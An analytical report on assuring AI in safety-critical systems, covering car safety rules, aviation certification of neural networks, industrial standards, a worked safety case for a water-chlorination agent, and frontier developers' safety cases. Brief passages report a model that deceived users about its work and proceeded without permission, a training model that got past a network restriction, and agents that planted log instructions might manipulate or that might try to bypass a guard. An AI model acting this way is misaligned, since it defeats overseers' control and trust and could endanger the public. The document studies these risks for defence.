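d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

where ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and c is the hardest the front car can brake. Take the braking car from the Simplex example, with v = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², which needs 56.6 metres to stop. If the front car travels at the same speed and c = 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 31.6 metres.

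The formula assumes that the front car never decelerates at more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car will stop just in time. But if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the rear car will hit it at about 16 m/s, even though it followed the rule exactly.

The essay originally claimed that if all cars followed such rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. After criticism, the author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for illegal acts, such as jaywalking, and for events such as lightning strikes. The author considers this a strong guarantee, because even a careful human driver can't prevent a reckless driver from hitting them. Critics reply that a car could meet the formal rules and still drive dangerously near pedestrians if the rules' assumptions about pedestrian behavior are wrong.

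The proof is about whether the car follows rules that assign responsibility, while someone crossing the road wants to know how likely the car is to hit them. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* acknowledges that good driving includes avoiding accidents, not just blame. RSS partly addresses this with rules for places where a parked car might hide someone, but those rules also need assumptions about how fast a hidden person might move.

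A regulator should therefore treat a proof about RSS much as it treats evidence that flight software meets its requirements. The proof can rule out important errors, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on such evidence alone. The regulator would still need crash statistics to show whether the proof's assumptions hold in traffic.

In the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one reader proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds only if the assumptions do. The author agreed and renamed the essay. A commenter preferred "guarantee", because a shop's guarantee also sets a standard without claiming mathematical certainty. But that comparison offers little reassurance about safety, because a shop's guarantee usually provides a refund after the product has failed.

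### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann describes the original goal as showing that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked the AI's actions.

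The programme has since dropped two parts of that plan. It had intended to pay a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, so ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof.

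Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now directs the programme, then gave up the gatekeeper goal because timely international agreement on it had become less likely. The new goal is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Power grids, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve.

Dalrymple preferred a verified firewall for infrastructure as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. A firewall's specification can be as simple as "no message without a valid signature gets through", which avoids nearly all the difficulty of defining harm.

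The best evidence that this can work is about a decade old. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew. Ammann's thesis reports no comparable result from Safeguarded AI so far. It does cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs, which would have taken human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. That is more code than the seL4 kernel contains, but while the test shows that AI can program quickly, it doesn't show that AI can prove the result correct.

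The programme's tools are meant to close that gap. One planned component is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so many AI agents could work on the same proof without having to trust one another. Ammann expects the remaining risk to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so another part of the programme develops ways for people to examine those. She also lists an unsolved problem with any proof about a physical device or an online service, which is how to give someone who receives the proof a good reason to believe that it describes the system they are using.

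Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, according to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which ends in late 2027. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The teams working on containment would need to prove properties of the container, which engineers can design to be provable, and could leave the agent inside it unverified.

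## What do certification bodies now accept from machine learning?

Aviation regulators require evidence in proportion to the harm a failure could do, not a proof that the whole system is safe. So far they will consider neural networks only where that harm is limited. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts nothing above Level C, the software level for major failure conditions. In the United States, the FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to certify a network at Level D, the level for minor failure conditions. Standards for cars and industrial plants give manufacturers much less guidance.

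### Data in place of design

Under DO-178C, engineers write down what software must do and derive the code from those requirements. For a camera system that warns a pilot of other aircraft, they can require it to detect an aircraft 2 kilometres away, but they can't write low-level requirements for how an aircraft looks from every side and in every light. Instead they collect labelled images, and training fits the weights to them. If no image shows a white glider against snow, the gap has the same effect as a missing requirement, but nobody will find it by reading the code or the weights.

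Measuring coverage won't reveal the gap either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage. They also warn that engineers train networks on powerful computers with software that may not suit an aircraft, and that the version that flies can differ subtly from the one they trained.

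### Learning assurance

EASA asks for learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training of a network. The maker must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (work on inputs that were not in its training data) and tolerate small disturbances. The right-hand column of this table illustrates the steps for the traffic detector.

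| Step | What the maker must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The conditions in which the system is meant to work | Daylight, no rain, aircraft up to 3 km away |
| Data | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data that suit the domain | Counts of gliders, helicopters and airliners against sky, cloud and ground |
| Training | How each version of the network came about | Records of the data, settings and training runs |
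| Trained network | Performance on independent data, generalisation and robustness | Miss rate on flights that played no part in training |
| Implementation | That conversion for the aircraft's computer did not degrade the network | A comparison of the two versions' outputs |

EASA prefers makers to rely as little as possible on the training software. Makers instead freeze the trained network and verify it. A maker that wants credit for the training process has to qualify the training environment. If the maker later changes the chip or software that runs the network, it must work out which evidence no longer holds. This precaution is sensible because Szász and colleagues built networks that worked in one environment and failed in another.

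The maker also has to quantify generalisation. Suppose it tests the traffic detector on 23,000 independent images of aircraft. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99% confidence that the true miss rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. If the detector missed 0.5% of the aircraft in the test, the maker could claim a miss rate of at most 1.5% in the same operating domain. But this rate is per image, while the limits for failure conditions are per flight hour.

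Level C, the current ceiling, is also about the highest level at which a manufacturer could check the results of learning assurance against a measured failure rate. At this level, a major failure condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or one year for a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The same fleet would need a century for Level B, where the limit is 10^-7 per hour. EASA, however, attributes the ceiling to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

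Makers can't avoid the ceiling by describing the network as a small part of a larger system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires the full rigour of the network's assigned level even when the network is one component among many. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, however, notes that design choices can reduce an AI component's criticality (MAA, 2025). The two positions are compatible if the rest of the system limits the harm the network can do. For example, a network whose commands pass through a verified monitor may deserve a lower level because its mistakes do less damage.

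EASA adds two requirements that have no close equivalent in DO-178C. Engineers must be able to justify the network's behaviour, and pilots must get explanations in time to use them. The system must also record data so that investigators can study its performance after an accident. Where nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

### Europe's rules in October 2026

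EASA set out these objectives in "concept papers", which are guidance, not law. But they have had some force since April 2022, when EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after companies proposed to put neural networks in their products. Special conditions set requirements for projects that existing rules don't fully cover, and this one required applicants using neural networks to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

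General rules are not yet final. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September, AVweb reported. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

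EASA separately grades AI by how much it leaves to people. A paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators describes four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions.
- Level 1 helps a person gather information or decide.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

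EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

These automation levels are easy to confuse with software levels, which reflect how much harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 assistant that recommends a turn could contribute to a catastrophe if the pilot follows bad advice, while a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photos overnight might do little harm. Guidance on Level 3 therefore doesn't by itself permit neural networks in software at Levels A and B.

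### A shared standard, and the FAA's doubts about it

Aircraft makers want a single machine learning standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as they already accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

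SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard whose first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. A company can't use the standard if its hazard assessment puts the network above Level C, and the committee had not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. The first issue also excludes security and human factors. A later issue should cover reinforcement learning.

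The draft follows steps much like EASA's and leaves DO-178C in force for the code that runs the network. It also treats a deployed network as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. "Correct" here seems to mean that the network meets its performance requirement, which can allow some errors. If the requirement allows the traffic detector to miss one aircraft in 100, a detector that misses one in 200 is correct.

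The FAA is concerned that the standard emphasises how companies develop a network over how the finished network performs. It expects applicants to write requirements for six properties of the network and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- its expected error on new inputs
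- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has a good point. Process rules work for ordinary software partly because people can review each requirement and line of code. Nobody can review a neural network's weights that way, so more of the evidence has to come from the network itself. Some of that evidence could come from proof, since a verifier can prove a bound on how much an output changes when each input stays within a set range.

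The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets principles instead of detailed rules. Under it, the FAA starts with non-critical uses, approves only networks that stay fixed after deployment, and relies on existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an "issue paper" for that project. The FAA also sponsors research into alternative methods. One of them replaces a long list of objectives with a few "overarching properties". Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE applied it to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway.

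### From agreed evidence to approval

Collins Aerospace has taken one network through the issue-paper process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a harmless function, classified at Level D, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It described the network and its operating domain, the data and training, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out what Collins has to show and how this evidence can show compliance. This approval does not in itself cover a product.

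A more ambitious candidate is a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, supplements existing traffic-warning systems by using cameras to find aircraft, such as gliders, that don't broadcast their position. Daedalean sought approval from EASA and the FAA at Level C, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025).

The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave it as early 2025. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits and the date had moved to the end of that year. EASA's AI programme manager then said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus completed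 its $225 million purchase of Daedalean around the turn of the year. No public report of an approval appears to exist as of early October 2026, and EASA's September paper on its AI work mentions no approved product.

Approval at Level C would still depend on judgements about pilots. Suppose an aircraft that no other system detects comes close once in 100 flight hours, and the camera system misses one such aircraft in 100. It then misses one every 10,000 hours, ten times the limit for a major condition. The maker could argue that pilots see nine out of ten of those aircraft, which would bring the rate down to the limit. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, and it was wrong. A pilot who relies on the detector may look out of the window less often. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that simply putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

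### ForMuLA and credit for proof

None of these aviation schemes requires a formal proof about a network. EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives. Its April 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, describes a joint project to find where these methods could help assure systems with machine learning, especially neural networks.

The project concentrated on two kinds of stability that EASA requires. A trained network is stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to a similar network. Current verifiers suit the first kind much better because they analyze one trained network, whereas the stability of a learning algorithm concerns all the networks that training might have produced.

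The test case was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. Collins also contributed a network of this kind to the verification contest. Suppose the network estimates 100 hours from a set of vibration readings. An engineer could use a verifier to try to prove that sensor noise of up to 1% never moves the estimate by more than five hours, and that the estimate never rises when the readings show more damage. But the network could satisfy both properties and still overestimate the life of every part by 50 hours, so the maker would also need to check the estimates against records of parts that wore out.

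According to EASA's page on a later research project, MLEAP, ForMuLA identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives (EASA). That is encouraging, though Collins had a commercial interest in the result. Slides by Cofer (2023), who works there, list positioning the company as a leader in this technology as one of the project's goals. A joint study also carries less weight than a rule specifying which tests a proof can replace, as DO-333 does for conventional software.

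Collins has since turned to generalisation. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound a network's error on unseen inputs by proof instead of statistics. Such a proof needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output at every input, not just those in a test set. That seems feasible when a network replaces an existing algorithm, as the altitude adviser does, but much harder when the input comes from a camera. A proof also can't show that the maker chose the right operating domain.

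EASA's September paper suggests that an AI tool that produces such evidence may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if engineers rely on the output unchecked. By that principle, a company could let an AI model write a proof and qualify only the small program that checks it.

### Cars and industrial plants

For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, ISO 26262 deals with whether engineers implemented a function correctly, ISO 21448 with whether the function is safe enough as specified, and ISO/PAS 8800 with whether people can trust the AI's decisions. For example, ISO 26262 would cover a software crash in a pedestrian detector, and ISO 21448 would cover a specification that ignores people lying in the road.

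ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges that no detailed requirements on a process or product can yet ensure an acceptably low risk from AI. The maker must therefore build an assurance argument for each project, with its own evidence. This approach is more flexible than aviation's and has no equivalent of the Level C ceiling, so a maker can try to justify using a neural network in a critical function such as braking. However, the result depends heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument.

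ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general guidance on AI in functional safety, is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology that no known methods can make acceptable. ISO and IEC began a follow-up, TS 22440, to turn such advice into requirements.

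*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that both ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Because this is only a recommendation, a car maker that proves a property of its network still has to persuade an assessor that the proof makes some other test unnecessary.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has even less guidance to work from. Its industrial facilities fall within the scope of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for protective systems such as emergency shutdowns, which doesn't cover neural networks at all. Fink and colleagues therefore borrow guidance from the newer AI standards. A safety engineer first identifies a danger, such as overheating. A control engineer turns this into temperature limits, and a specialist in formal methods writes the limits as formulas that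 a verifier can read. They usually repeat the process several times, because the three professions use different terms and tools.

One CERN project verified a neural network that controls a cooling tower. The network learns to imitate the usual controller for such a task, which needs a lot of computing because it predicts the effects of possible actions and searches for the best one. One property the engineers checked was whether the network could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range, such as 40% to 60% of the maximum. They asked a verifier to prove that no permitted input produces a speed in that range. A counterexample would be the desired result, because it is an input for which the network does use those speeds. A proof would mean that the network could never run the fan in that range.

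This is a useful check on a controller, but it doesn't show that the network picks the right speed at the right time, or that the water never gets hotter than, for example, 60°C. Proving the temperature bound would also require a model of the tower. Fink and colleagues report that most methods that combine such a model with the network cover only a fixed number of steps. Lyapunov and barrier functions can remove that restriction, but they are hard to find for large networks.

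A plant can avoid much of the difficulty by using the network only for everyday control and leaving the emergency shutdown to conventional equipment. But if the network lets the plant overheat more often than the old controller did, the shutdown has to be more reliable to keep the plant as safe. Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, and the old controller lets the plant overheat once in ten years. The plant then overheats without being shut down once in 10,000 years on average. If the network lets it overheat once a year, the average becomes once in 1,000 years. To restore the old figure, the plant would need a shutdown ten times as reliable, which is one SIL higher.

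## What engineering practice would bring AI up to these standards?

An engineer who wants to use AI in a critical system can try to make the AI itself trustworthy, or can design the rest of the system so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer the second approach, because classical assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how each critical component behaves, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would surround the network with layers of simpler guards, such as the monitors and fallbacks of a Simplex system.

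### Trusting the AI or guarding it

Guarding works well when an ordinary program can recognise a dangerous action. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that guarding gets harder as the AI does more of the work. Four uses illustrate the range.

| Use of AI | What an outside check can cover | What still depends on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Stopping distance | Detecting the obstacle, if the guard needs AI to see |
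| Planning deliveries | Vehicle loads and drivers' hours | Whether the plan is a good one |
| Writing software | Types, tests and proofs of stated properties | Whether the program does what the user wanted |
| Answering research questions | Whether the cited sources exist | Nearly everything else |

The case for making the AI itself trustworthy is strongest for research questions. A guard can't check a new scientific argument without understanding it, so the guard would have to be another AI, and the two models may make the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate guard may be less independent of the model it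 checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they conclude that "we should stop trying to align AI models", where aligning means training a model to act as people intend. Even in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a guarded system, training that makes unsafe commands ten times rarer also makes the limit on accidents ten times lower. But engineers can claim that improvement only as far as they can measure it.

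Guarding suits machines and agents with a small number of actions that a program can check. Open-ended advice and research have to rely mostly on the model's training, and no current method could support a SIL claim for them. It makes sense to limit those uses to tasks where people can tolerate a mistake or catch it in time.

### Hazards, operating domain and frozen versions

Suppose a water company gives a language-model agent write access to the controller that adds chlorine to drinking water. The agent reads sensor data and maintenance logs and sets the target concentration. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much can make people ill.

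Hazard analysis comes before the specification because it determines what the specification must contain. The company's engineers list the ways the agent could contribute to harm. It might set the wrong target, act on readings from a broken sensor, switch off an alarm, or follow an instruction planted in a maintenance log. The engineers then write a requirement for each danger. To keep the agent from switching off an alarm, for example, they require that it have no access to alarm settings.

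The planted instruction is easy to miss because it can fall outside both security testing and safety review. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes security testers who look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks only the machinery. Both can approve a system that a manipulated input would make dangerous. The remedy is to have both groups work on one list, which mainly takes time from people who know the plant.

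Makers of aircraft and industrial equipment do this routinely. AI developers analyse, in general terms, a few dangers of their models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A developer doesn't know the water company's plant, so it can't do the company's analysis.

The company must also state the operating domain. Engineers can describe the light and weather in which an image classifier will work, but they have no similar way to describe which maintenance logs an agent will handle correctly. Defining the domain by the state of the plant is easier. The agent might have write access only when the flow is within its normal range and two chlorine sensors agree. Outside those conditions, a conventional controller takes over. The company then loses the agent's help in unusual conditions,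 when it might be most valuable, but those are also the conditions in which the company has the least evidence of how the agent behaves.

A test result applies only to the version tested. A frozen build fixes the weights, the software that runs them, the prompt, the tools and the settings for choosing tokens. A reproducible build also gives the same output for the same input, so investigators can replay a bad decision. This requires fixing the random seed and the order in which numbers are added, which usually makes the model slower.

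Aircraft makers already control versions this strictly, but a company that rents a model over the internet may be unable to. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier can make changes to the model that the system owner does not control. Many suppliers offer dated versions but eventually retire them, while a water plant runs for decades. The company could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep the file indefinitely, though the model might be less capable.

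### Change control when models change every few weeks

Changing any part of the build makes some of the evidence out of date. The company might use rules like these for the chlorine agent.

| Change | What the engineers repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| New chip or software library | A comparison of outputs, and any proof that assumed the old arithmetic |
| New tool for the agent | The hazard analysis, then the tests |
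| New limits on the chlorine target | The proof about the limits and the approval of a process engineer |

New weights require the most testing. Suppose the company wants evidence that the agent asks for a forbidden chlorine level less than once in 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that takes 3,000 hours without such a request, or 12.5 days on ten plants. Evidence for a limit of once in 100,000 hours would take the same ten plants 3.4 years. A thousand simulated plants could provide that evidence in 12.5 days, if the simulation is realistic enough.

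Frontier developers release models faster than field evidence can accumulate. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, then cancelled the release. In a commentary from the time, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the release cycle too fast and quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it deceived users more about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. An engineer therefore can't assume that a newer model is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

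Repeating the old tests may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks behaved badly in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI discovered this when its staff used the model. It then paused their access and wrote new tests based on the failures.

It would be easier for the water company to skip most model releases than to test every one. It could change models once a year and spend a month on testing. A frozen model keeps its known weaknesses, including any that attackers discover after the freeze, so the company needs a way to withdraw write access quickly. It also helps if the safety claim depends mostly on the guard, because the guard can stay the same when the model changes.

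### Independent checks and incident reports

In aviation, people outside the development team carry out some of the checks, and a regulator can refuse approval. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but researchers told Boise State Public Radio that this falls far short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

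OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but access to staff matters because employees often know which tests their team skipped. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance. The direct cost of this access is small, and companies are probably more worried about leaks and what the assessors might publish.

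Incident reporting takes even fewer resources, and it accounts for much of aviation's safety record. Independent investigators examine accidents, and crews can report near misses in confidence. In the AI industry, Anthropic might never have found its own three break-ins if OpenAI had not disclosed the one at Hugging Face.

AI incident reporting is still mostly voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would include ways to classify, track and report incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report. National governments would decide whether to make them law. A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and bad publicity that competitors can avoid by staying silent, so requiring every company to report would probably produce more reports than a voluntary system.

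### An assurance case for the chlorine agent

An assurance case, often called a safety case when it concerns safety, puts all this evidence into one argument. Lee and colleagues describe its three elements: a claim that is either true or false, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims break down into smaller ones. The top-level claim in Kapusta and colleagues' framework covers a system only within its defined scope, and the same restriction applies here:

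*While the plant is within its operating domain, the agent's write access causes unsafe water to leave the plant less than once in a million hours.*

This rate is the upper end of the SIL 2 range. The plant has a gateway, a small conventional program that passes the agent's requests to the chlorine controller. The gateway accepts only targets between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre and changes of at most 0.2 milligrams per litre in an hour. The plant and these figures are invented.

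| Claim | Evidence | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis missed no serious danger | Expert review, records of past incidents | **No.** Review can find omissions but can't show that none remain |
| The gateway rejects every forbidden request | Proof about its code, tests on the real computer | Yes |
| The agent has no other route to the pumps or to the gateway's settings | Separate computer, verified isolation, attempted break-ins | Yes, if the gateway has few connections |
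| No sequence of permitted requests makes the water unsafe | Proof about a model of the tank, measurements from the plant | Only as far as the model matches the plant |
| Sensors, pumps and the gateway's hardware rarely fail dangerously | Failure rates, duplicate sensors, regular tests | Yes |
| The agent makes a forbidden request less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without one | Yes in ordinary use, **no** under attack |
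| Text in a maintenance log can't manipulate the agent | Trial attacks | **No** |
| The agent never tries to get around the gateway | Behaviour tests, monitoring | **No** |
| Operators don't loosen the limits because the agent persuades them to | A rule that an engineer must check independent data first | Partly, since people may not follow the rule |

A good design doesn't depend on claims that nobody can support. If the gateway works, has no bypass and permits only safe sequences, the water stays safe even when an attacker uses a planted instruction to take complete control of the agent. The company then doesn't have to prove that the agent is honest or immune to manipulation, so it could use a very capable model that it doesn't understand.

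*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that each step in an argument be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. This is stricter than asking whether the evidence looks convincing, and it reveals missing claims. Without the last row of the table, for instance, the argument would fail, because an operator could follow the agent's advice and raise the upper limit to 10.

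With one forbidden request per 1,000 hours and Rushby's 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous flaw, the formula for guarded systems again gives a harm rate of at most once in 10 million hours. This is a tenth of the target rate, which leaves room for hardware failures and errors in the tank model. But Rushby's estimate is for flight software, and the water company would have to justify using it for its own gateway.

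During an attack, the agent might try to get past the gateway every second, so an hourly failure rate based on ordinary use no longer applies. The relevant figure is the 1 in 10,000 chance that the gateway has a flaw at all. That chance may be acceptable for one plant, but if a thousand plants buy the same gateway, they all share any flaw it has, and one attacker could harm them all.

The case still depends on how complete the hazard analysis is. Engineers can miss hazards in systems without AI too, as Boeing's did with MCAS. But a language model adds dangers that plant engineers have less experience with, so the company should expect to miss more of them at first. Incident reports from other plants would be the best way to find them.

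### Do AI-written proofs change the cost?

The gateway's code needs a proof, and such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. The developers of seL4 estimated that its first proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the kernel's own proof and the rest on tools and methods. The kernel has 10,000 lines, so at 11 person-years for the kernel, a 500-line gateway would take about half a person-year. A large water company might pay for that once, but not after every change.

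AI models can now write many such proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, from 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the steps. On a related test in which models only had to complete proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Current models would very likely do better on all of these tests.

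Most benchmark problems are single functions, while the proof of a kernel involves hundreds of functions that depend on one another, so these percentages don't carry over to large programs. The gateway is much closer in size to the benchmarks. A failed attempt does no harm because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again, so a success rate of 27% mainly affects how much computing the proof takes.

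An error in the specification is more dangerous because the checker can't detect it. VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, tested specification writing separately from coding and proving, on 189 programming problems in Lean. With one attempt at each, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems and a successful proof for 3.6%. Only 51.0% of its specifications were both sound and complete, meaning they excluded wrong answers without excluding right ones. Models have improved since then, but even if 99% of a model's specifications were right, they would be too unreliable to use without review.

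A specification might require that the gateway never pass on a target outside 1 to 3. A gateway that rejects every request would satisfy it, and so would one that reads the agent's numbers as milligrams per litre when the controller uses grams. A process engineer would notice both mistakes quickly in a trial but might miss them in a page of formal logic.

Tan tested a mix of automatic checks and human judgement on the design of an aircraft wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI model wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The later stress calculation gave favourable results, but the evidence that it was precise enough did not meet the standard set beforehand, so the workflow referred the decision to an engineer instead of passing the design.

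AI-written proofs should therefore make change control much less work for guards and other conventional software. If the company changes the gateway's limits, a model can repair the proof overnight and a small checker can confirm it. People still have to review the specification, and that may become most of the work. The proofs don't help with claims about the agent, because nobody has a specification for "never tries to get around the gateway" that a verifier could check against the agent's weights.

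### What the frontier developers have promised

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy. By 2025, the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting work when safeguards were inadequate. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

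The guidelines borrow several practices from older industries, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it.
- The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
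- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once.
- After a serious incident, the company publishes what it found and what it changed.

The automatic pause would correct a weakness from the summer, when staff received a warning and decided to let the evaluation continue. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had extended the approach by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

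These practices have already cost OpenAI money and delayed its work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that expanded monitoring in August added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. After a model in training got past a network restriction in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed matters because staff may otherwise have up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false.

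David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, argues in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that AI companies lack the redundancy and careful planning of a nuclear plant. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed so far.

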